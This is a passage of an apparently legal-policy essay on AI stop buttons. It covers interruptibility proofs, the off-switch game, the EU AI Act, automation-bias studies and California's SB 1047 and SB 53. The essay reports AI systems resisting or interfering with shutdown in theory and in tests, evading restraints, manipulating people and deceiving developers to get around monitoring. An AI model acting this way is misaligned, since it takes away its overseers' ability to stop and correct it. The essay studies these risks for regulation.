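The proofs also require the button to fail sometimes while the robot is learning, because constant interruptions could keep the robot from exploring. The chance that a press works starts below 100% and rises towards it. In the proof for an idealized, all-purpose learner, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. It would be odd for a safety law to allow such failures, although a system that has finished learning would not need the allowance.

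Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to *policy search*, which adjusts a system's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This is a serious gap today because most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy search. They also left open the case of a planned shutdown, which would matter more to a hospital than to most users. In that case, the system should use the advance notice to wind down its tasks with little disruption.

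### Objections, replies and the consequence for law

The simplest objection is that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The standard reply, the coffee robot example, is a good one for any system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal. It is less clear that the example describes a language model, which may not have one stable goal. However, some models have interfered with shutdown in tests since 2025, so lawmakers can no longer treat the problem as purely theoretical.

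A year before the off-switch game appeared, Soares and colleagues objected to relying on a machine's uncertainty about what people want. Such a machine still learns what people want by some rule, and its designers may have got that rule wrong. In their example, a machine must maximize people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

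The off-switch game only partly answers this objection, which still seems valid. In the model, the robot treats a press of the switch as evidence that its action was bad, so a protest does count. But this works only if the designers have correctly described how human choices reveal human values, the step that the objection calls into question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effect of errors in that description to future work. They also conceded that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

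*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes reversing the incentive by building systems whose goal is to be shut down, so that one that escaped human control would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Such a system might manipulate people into pressing the button, a worry that goes back to the 2015 paper. The 2024 paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

A legally required switch should therefore work without the model's cooperation. All these methods depend on something inside the system, such as how it scores outcomes, how unsure it is or how it learned, and an inspector would have trouble checking any of these. An inspector could much more easily check whether a company can cut off a model's servers and accounts. This kind of outside switch may not always be enough, since Soares and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might get around restraints that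 looked solid to its makers. That is a reason to keep working on cooperative systems, but a legislature can require an outside switch now.

### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee backed a report on robots by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. The committee's press release, which the Catholic doctors' federation FIAMC republished in *Robots*, proposed a voluntary code recommending kill switches so people could turn robots off in emergencies. News coverage was more dramatic. *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) presented the switches as an example of rules Europe urgently needed.

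The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, but the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) mentions kill switches once, in an annex. A model "licence for designers" advises designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches) that should be consistent with reasonable design objectives". It does not specify who may use the switch, how fast it must work or what happens to a designer who leaves it out. The qualification about design objectives would also have given a reluctant manufacturer an easy excuse for omitting the switch.

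The resolution's proposed definition of a "smart robot" required at least some physical form, so a model running only on servers would have fallen outside it. The resolution also recognized that switching a machine off can be dangerous, and warned that hacking or switching off a device implanted in a person's body could endanger that person's life. For vital medical devices, it recommended that independent bodies hold the means to maintain and repair them, and that manufacturers give those bodies the design instructions and source code. This was an early proposal for continuity of service, and it was more specific than the line about kill switches.

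None of this was legally binding. The Parliament cannot formally propose most EU laws, so it used the resolution to ask the European Commission to draft a directive on civil law rules for robotics. The Commission could refuse if it gave reasons.

The Commission replied in May 2017, declining to create the robotics agency that the Parliament wanted and offering an advisory body instead, the National Law Review reported. The Commission was also reviewing the EU's rules on defective products and on machinery. The initiatives described by the National Law Review did not include a kill-switch requirement for robots.

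The EU has made little more progress on civil liability, the resolution's main subject. The Parliament asked again for legislation in 2020, and the Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in September 2022, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission later withdrew the proposal. In December 2025 the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The EU's binding stop-button rule for AI is in a separate law, the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021.

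## 2021 to 2026: stop buttons and fail-safe plans in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. A *high-risk* system is one that a company markets for a listed sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants or protecting a water supply, or as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts and medical devices. The *provider* is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organization that uses it. The stop-button and robustness rules cover only high-risk systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, on which companies build other products, and does not require a stop button.

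### How the stop-button clause changed

The Commission's draft of April 2021 required that overseers be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. It did not specify what state the system should be in afterwards. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Council wanted overseers to have this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". Parliament wanted the interruption to halt the system in a safe state, except if human interference would increase the risks or hurt the system's performance.

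Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that drew on both. They kept the safe state but dropped Parliament's exception, which would have been a large loophole because stopping a system almost always hurts its performance. They also kept "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can still argue that a particular system needs no stop button. That argument is reasonable for a program that ranks job applications overnight, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking, but much weaker for a program that moves a valve.

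Under a second qualification in the final text (the European Commission's current version), the provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible" or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The "stop button" may therefore be only a written instruction to the deployer. The article sets no maximum time for the halt and does not define a safe state.

### What "may" leaves optional

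The next article, the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers backups. It says high-risk systems "shall be as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it requires technical and organizational measures to that end. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", such as a backup or a fail-safe plan, but redundancy is not compulsory. A provider could rely on a simpler design or more testing instead, and an authority seeking to penalize it would have to show that the system was not resilient enough, not merely that it had no backup.

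Fail-safe plans are also optional, and they are closer to an automatic kill switch than to a spare server. *Recital 75* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes them as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when it encounters certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries.

The article is also about keeping the AI system working, not about keeping the service going after somebody stops the system. It does not cover frontier models as such, because only high-risk systems must meet these requirements, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55, which requires risk management and cybersecurity but has no clause on backups.

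### Missing standards and later dates

Technical standards were supposed to fill in the details, and in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. Until the standards bodies finish it, providers have no agreed European answer to questions such as how fast a stop must work, whereas makers of factory machines have had a standard for emergency stops for years.

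*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products, citing the late standards as a reason. Deployers' duties start on the same dates. For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

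This exemption is generous for a safety rule. It spares companies from rebuilding products designed before the standards existed, but it also gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged. AI software changes often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption when they are updated, but a supplier of industrial control software that rarely changes could keep it for many years.

### An example: chlorine at a waterworks

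Suppose a town's waterworks uses an AI system to set the chlorine dose. The system counts as a safety component, and so as high-risk, because its failure would endanger health by leaving germs in the water or adding enough chlorine to make people ill. Software that only schedules pumps to save electricity would normally not be high-risk, unless a malfunction could endanger people.

The hard part of the design is choosing the safe state. If the stop button only switches off the AI, the dosing pump may keep its last setting, which may be the dose that made somebody press the button. If the button stops the pump as well, the town gets untreated water. A better design switches the pump to a simple controller that adds a fixed amount of chlorine per cubic meter. Another closes the outlet and supplies the town from a tank of treated water. If the town uses 6,000 cubic meters a day and the tank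 holds 2,000, the staff have eight hours to find the fault.

The provider has to build this stop or specify it for the waterworks to install. It also has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible. A second chlorine sensor would be an obvious way to add resilience. In non-binding guidance, AESIA goes further and asks for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately, however autonomous it is, and a continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supported.

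In a companion guide on robustness, AESIA tells providers to add an automatic shutdown that triggers when nobody answers an alert within a safe time. Providers should also supply automatic backups of models and data, ideally with a second location such as secure cloud hosting, and tools for recovering from a failure. At the waterworks, the automatic shutdown would have to reach the same safe state as the button. Otherwise, if a night-shift worker missed an alert, the shutdown could leave the town without chlorine.

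The European Commission's *Article 26* also places duties on the waterworks itself. It must assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If its staff have reason to think the system endangers health even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately and then the authority.

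AGORA's *EU AI Act* defines a *serious incident* as one in which an AI system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and most other incidents within 15 days. If the staff press the stop button in time and nobody falls ill, there is no serious incident, and the authority would learn of the fault only through the separate duty to report risks.

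The Act does not require the waterworks to keep a manual dosing method or practice using it. EU cybersecurity law requires larger water suppliers to plan for business continuity, but only in general terms. A waterworks could therefore have a lawful stop button that staff hesitate to press because nobody on the shift remembers how to run the plant without the AI.

### Whether the overseer will notice

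All of this depends on a person noticing the fault and acting on it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag certain events, students using it responded to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments contradicted it.

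Professionals are also prone to automation bias, although experience helped considerably in one study. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

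Reaction time is a separate problem. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take back control of a simulated self-driving car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if the driver had been reading, and the slowest driver took about 26 seconds. People would probably react faster in an emergency, but a delay of several seconds is still serious in a car or a trading system. It hardly matters at the waterworks, where bad water takes much longer than that to reach the taps and the danger is that nobody notices for hours.

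These were simulations and laboratory tasks in which the automation failed far more often than a decent industrial system would. The results probably overstate how well people notice failures, since people tend to watch a machine less closely the longer it works without trouble.

Article 14 addresses overreliance by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness seems to reduce only one of the two kinds of error that overreliance causes. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of failures they missed when the machine gave no warning. Working in pairs reduced neither. This raises doubts about the Act's rule that two people must verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, although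 the Act requires them to check separately and the pairs in the experiment worked together.

AESIA suggests that the provider supply a "forced error" mode, available only in test environments, that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer would then record whether its staff catch them. In the agency's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose and the doctor has to spot it. This is a good and inexpensive idea, but people who know they are being tested are likely to be more alert than usual. The test should also include faults that trigger no alert, since training did not help people catch those.

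The evidence favors automatic fail-safes over a person with a button wherever a fault can go unnoticed. Automatic stops also cause false alarms, which interrupt the service and tempt staff to disable the stops. For chlorine they seem worthwhile despite this, and an authority could reasonably read "as resilient as possible" as requiring a fail-safe there. But the drafters made the button compulsory, with qualifications, and the fail-safe optional, which is the wrong way round for a system whose faults can go unnoticed.

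### How quickly an authority can stop a system

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the product-safety procedure that national authorities follow. The authority first evaluates the system. If it finds the system breaks the rules, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other governments and the Commission then have three months to object. Under the European Commission's *Article 81*, the Commission reviews disputed measures, and if it finds one justified, every member state must restrict the system.

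Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds a high-risk system dangerous must make the operator remove the risk, even if the system meets every requirement. This power is sensible while the standards are unfinished.

The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, well before the stop-button duty takes effect. It is probably of little use against high-risk systems until December 2027, because few duties apply to them before then.

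An emergency shutdown order requires a company to stop first and argue afterwards. The EU's general rules on market surveillance normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against its product. The law lets the authority skip this step in urgent cases, so a quick ban is possible. But the ordinary process takes weeks, and Knight Capital's trading software did its damage in 45 minutes. In a fast-moving incident, the deployer or the provider will have to stop the system before the authority can act.

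The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office is the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities remain responsible for systems for critical infrastructure, such as waterworks, even when a frontier developer makes both the model and the system.

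A national authority that suspects a breach in a case the AI Office handles can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Before the office formally finds a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. It may instead accept binding commitments from the company. These procedures suit a dispute over paperwork better than an AI system that is out of control. However, the European Union's regulation also gives the office the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority, including withdrawal and recall, and the exception for urgent cases applies to the office too.

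Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider that leaves out a required stop button or a deployer that fails to suspend a dangerous system. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company obeys. Daily penalties are better for enforcing a shutdown because a company that ignores a recall pays more the longer it waits.

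For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on Article 93, its power to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer its own measures, and may then make those measures binding and end the matter. The Act defines recall of an AI system as returning it, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but does not define recall of a model. A court might well apply the same meaning. For a hosted model, that would mean closing access for European customers, but it would do little about open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

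### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the frontier models, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets deadlines for these reports. A company that signs the Code promises to report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the escape or theft of model weights. The deadline is 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code with Chinese and American rules.

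The first report can be incomplete. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, describing the causes and its response. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues think this principle encourages companies to share information quickly. It may, but a company that expects lawsuits will still word its reports carefully.

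The Code is less specific about corrective action. If a signatory judges that a model's systemic risks have become unacceptable, it must reduce them and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. One of the four risks it must always assess is loss of control, which includes people's inability to shut a model down. But the signatory sets the thresholds in its own safety framework and chooses the measures, and the Code sets no deadline for stopping a model. A signatory could therefore report an incident on day two and still be running the model on day ten if it judged the risk acceptable.

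The Code binds only the companies that sign it. By August 2025 these included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and show by other means that it does. Signing does not prove compliance, since the European Union's 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code and make it valid across the EU, so it can no longer hold Meta to the two-day deadline that way.

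## 2024: California's vetoed duty to build a full shutdown

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required companies to be able to shut down their largest models. The requirement would have applied whatever people used the models for, unlike the EU's stop-button rule, which depends on a system's use. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

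### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. That computing threshold was roughly ten times what any model at the time had used, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill also covered any model made by *fine-tuning* (further training) a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could revise the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

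The developer would have had to have the shutdown capability in place before training began. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any *derivatives* under the developer's control. Derivatives included exact copies and copies combined with other software, such as agents. The duty would have applied whether or not the public had access, so it would have covered a large enough model in internal testing, the setting in which the Hugging Face break-in began two years later.

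The list of derivatives appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $2 million might be neither a derivative nor the original model. A court would probably have treated such a copy as the original, but a company could have argued otherwise.

The bill did not define "promptly" or say how to carry out a shutdown. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document defending the bill, presented the choice of method as a freedom for developers. That freedom is reasonable because companies run their servers differently. The lack of a time limit is harder to defend, since a company that needed six hours could have called that prompt.

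The bill would also have required the developer to write and follow a safety protocol describing in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version, show the full version to the state attorney general on request and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. This would have linked the kill switch to an emergency plan, with shutdown conditions that the developer chose but could not quietly ignore afterwards.

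When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Neither the February bill nor the committee's June draft contained this instruction. It applied only at the moment of shutdown, and the bill did not require the developer to find out beforehand which hospitals or utilities relied on the model, or to arrange backups for them. A developer that did not know who relied on the model would have had little information for judging the risk in an emergency.

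### A second switch, and the penalties

S.B. 1047 put a separate duty on the operators of large *computing clusters*, often cloud companies renting machines to the developer. To meet the definition, a cluster needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that minimum capacity would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold for a covered model.

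If a customer used enough capacity to train such a model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. Giving the operator this ability is a sensible precaution in case a developer loses control of its own systems. EU rules similarly require both exchanges and trading firms to have a kill function.

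This second switch had gaps too. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so a customer who rented a few servers to run a dangerous model would not have triggered the duty. The final text also dropped an earlier draft's reference to shutting down "in the event of an emergency", and did not specify when the operator should act or who could tell it to.

The attorney general could sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Cluster operators faced much smaller penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million in total for related violations.

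The percentage penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this limit responded to worries about premature enforcement. The limit works poorly for a kill switch requirement, because a missing switch does no harm until an emergency. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a company to build one, but as Calvin acknowledged, California courts grant such injunctions only when there is a threat of irreparable injury.

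The same amendments removed most of the bill's provisions for shutdown orders. Under the June draft, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model's weights, either after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. The August version no longer named either remedy, though a judge could probably still have ordered either one through an ordinary injunction. The June draft would also have required a new state office to advise on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. The August amendments removed the office, and the final text did not assign that task to anyone else.

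### How the shutdown clause changed

The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". It did not specify which person, so a cautious developer could have read the definition as covering every copy anywhere. But the duty ended once the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had dangerous capabilities.

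By 5 June Wiener had narrowed the clause to machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator. He had also added an exception for models that people obtained under a license the owner neither negotiated separately nor granted at its discretion. A typical open license fits that description. The California Chamber of Commerce complained, with some justification, that the exception was needlessly hard to interpret.

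Later that month the committee proposed replacing all this with the list of three things to stop. Its draft applied the limit "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the model itself. An exact copy counted as a derivative, so the duty probably already excluded downloaded copies. The final text applied the limit to the model too. It also defined a full shutdown as stopping "all" of the three things, where the draft had said "any", which ruled out the argument that halting a training run was enough.

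The committee wanted to let companies build the switch into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. This was probably the most useful of the changes, because such a switch does not depend on the model following a shutdown command.

### The problem of published weights

No wording could have made the full-shutdown clause work for open-weight models. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and 10,000 people download them. Requiring the company to be able to stop every copy would effectively ban publishing the weights. If the law covered only the copies the company controls, the company could comply by switching off its own servers while the 10,000 downloaded copies kept running.

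Hiding a switch inside the published files would not help much, because whoever has the files can alter them. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, described safety precautions on open models as "trivial to undo". The same problem applies to stolen weights, for which the bill relied on cybersecurity requirements and a duty to report a theft within 72 hours.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that open-weight developers lose control of a model by design once somebody downloads it, and that the bill did not explain how a shutdown switch could work after that. The alliance thought the legislation seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune (2024) that people would hesitate to build on a program if they feared someone might delete it.

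The sponsors replied that the duty did not extend that far. *Lies and deception*, by Lovely, quotes Wiener as saying that the bill "has never required" developers to keep a switch for derivatives outside their control. Marcus made the same point to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* listed the scope of the kill switch among four subjects on which opponents had made false claims. The sponsors were right about the text as passed. Wiener's "never" is too generous to the February wording, which the AI Alliance seems to have been answering, but that wording had been removed long before Li's essay appeared in August.

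Open-weight developers had a stronger objection to the duties that applied before release. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a *critical harm*. The bill defined this as mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes committed by an AI, or comparably grave harm. Because derivatives counted, the developer of an open model would have had to consider changes that strangers might make later. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought it essentially impossible for such developers to track those changes, and expected compliance to remain a significant burden despite the amendments. Opponents also feared that companies like Meta would stop publishing models to reduce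 their liability, leaving startups with nothing to build on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

The amendments partly answered this. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model, and used enough computing power, would have taken over responsibility as the new developer. The original developer would not have been liable for damage that a malicious user could have done without its model. Bengio (2024), a pioneer of modern AI who supported the bill, argued for keeping some duty in place by pointing to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could withdraw the model once it had been released.

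Bengio's argument seems right. If nobody can undo a release, the law has to act before the release, and a shutdown clause is the wrong tool. Mowshowitz, more bluntly, thought the exemption undermined the clause's safety purpose because it spared the models that are impossible to stop. But a release test depends on reliable testing methods, and in 2024 those were immature. House Science Committee Democrats warned that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped".

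### Cost, vagueness and innovation

Much of the opposition to the bill had little to do with the shutdown requirement. Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 startup founders joined the startup investor Y Combinator in warning that vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024). *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), described the bill as a regressive tax that startups, unlike large companies, could not afford. Fortune (2024) reported in July that other critics said the bill would help China take the lead.

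Supporters answered that a company spending $100 million on one training run is not a small business. That answers most of the argument about direct costs, but not the worry about startups that depend on other companies' open models. Mowshowitz complained that the dollar threshold would exempt too many models as computing got cheaper. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations might already cost only $70 million. At that price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied, and that amount would have grown every year.

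The legislature responded to some valid criticisms of the bill's drafting. An early version let developers claim an exemption for harmless models, but they had to decide before training whether a model qualified. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and the committee removed the exemption. In August Wiener replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. These changes moved some companies closer to supporting the bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

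OpenAI remained opposed to the bill and argued that Congress was the better place to regulate national security risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Wiener replied, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the company had not criticized a single provision, including the requirement that it be able to shut down models in its own possession. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it agreed with that requirement, but the loudest complaints about the kill switch concerned copies outside the developer's control, which the clause no longer covered by August.

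### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected to how the bill chose its targets. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

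The veto message does not mention the shutdown clause or open weights. The governor was right that a dangerous small model would have escaped the duty, but that is a reason to extend the duty rather than drop it. His other objection, that the bill ignored where a model is used, is weaker, because the same weights may answer a homework question and run an agent inside a bank, and a developer cannot know all the uses before training starts. A rule based on use can require a waterworks to install a stop button, but it doesn't ensure that the developer can stop the model everywhere else.

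Newsom's call for evidence was stronger in 2024 than it would be now, because most of the tests in which models interfered with their own shutdown came later. But the shutdown clause would have been a fairly small burden for a company that runs its own models. Such a company has reason to be able to stop its own servers whatever frontier AI turns out to do, as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty automated trading showed.

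On the same day, Newsom announced that three academics and policy experts would help develop guardrails (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). One was Li, who had campaigned against the bill. Newsom also signed a law requiring the state's emergency office to assess the threats AI posed to critical infrastructure. The office was already examining energy, and he directed it to cover water in the coming year and communications after that. These measures were useful groundwork for emergency planning, but they did not require any developer to be able to stop a model.

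### Voluntary promises and the 2025 law

Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had already agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Marcus argued that the commitments companies had made in Seoul and at the White House already covered much of what S.B. 1047 would require.

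The Seoul promise only partly overlaps with S.B. 1047's shutdown requirement. It covers the decision to stop a dangerous model but not the equipment needed to do so, so a company could sincerely intend to stop a model and then discover that it had no working way to do it. The bill would have required developers to have the means to stop before training began, with an auditor checking every year. Each company also set its own Seoul thresholds, and no court could enforce them. S.B. 1047 would also have let developers choose their conditions for a shutdown, but it would have made it unlawful to disregard them.

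The Seoul commitments had a wider reach, since they included companies from several countries and did not depend on one state's legislature. They may also have made a statute easier to defend, because a company that has promised to stop in an emergency would struggle to argue that being able to stop is an unreasonable burden.

California's next attempt, S.B. 53 of 2025, covered emergency plans and incident reporting but left out the shutdown duty. While it was still a bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had rewritten the 2024 clause, proposed a much weaker substitute in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and a company could have complied by answering no. CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that Newsom returned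 to parts of the vetoed bill in September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI.

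## 2025: emergency plans and incident reporting for frontier developers

Newsom signed S.B. 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed S.B. 1047. The new law requires companies to publish a safety framework and report incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with largely the same wording. None of the three laws requires companies to rehearse for an emergency.

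### What California requires

Most of the duties fall on *large frontier developers*, companies that have trained a frontier model and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists ten topics that such a company's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, its use of outside testers and the security of unreleased model weights. The eighth topic is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and the law contains almost nothing else about emergency planning.

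The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A framework that names the person on each shift who can stop a model would comply, but a paragraph about having an incident team probably would too. Nobody has to decide in advance when to stop a model, keep a list of people to call, or practice responding to an emergency. The state doesn't have to plan for one either, unlike the governments around a nuclear plant.

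The company must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months by default.

The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members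 of the public can also file reports, through the portal on Cal OES's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) page.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a startup that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break the law but not face this fine.

### Incidents outside the definition

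The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risk by the possibility of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
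- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone was hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to report the same theft within five days.

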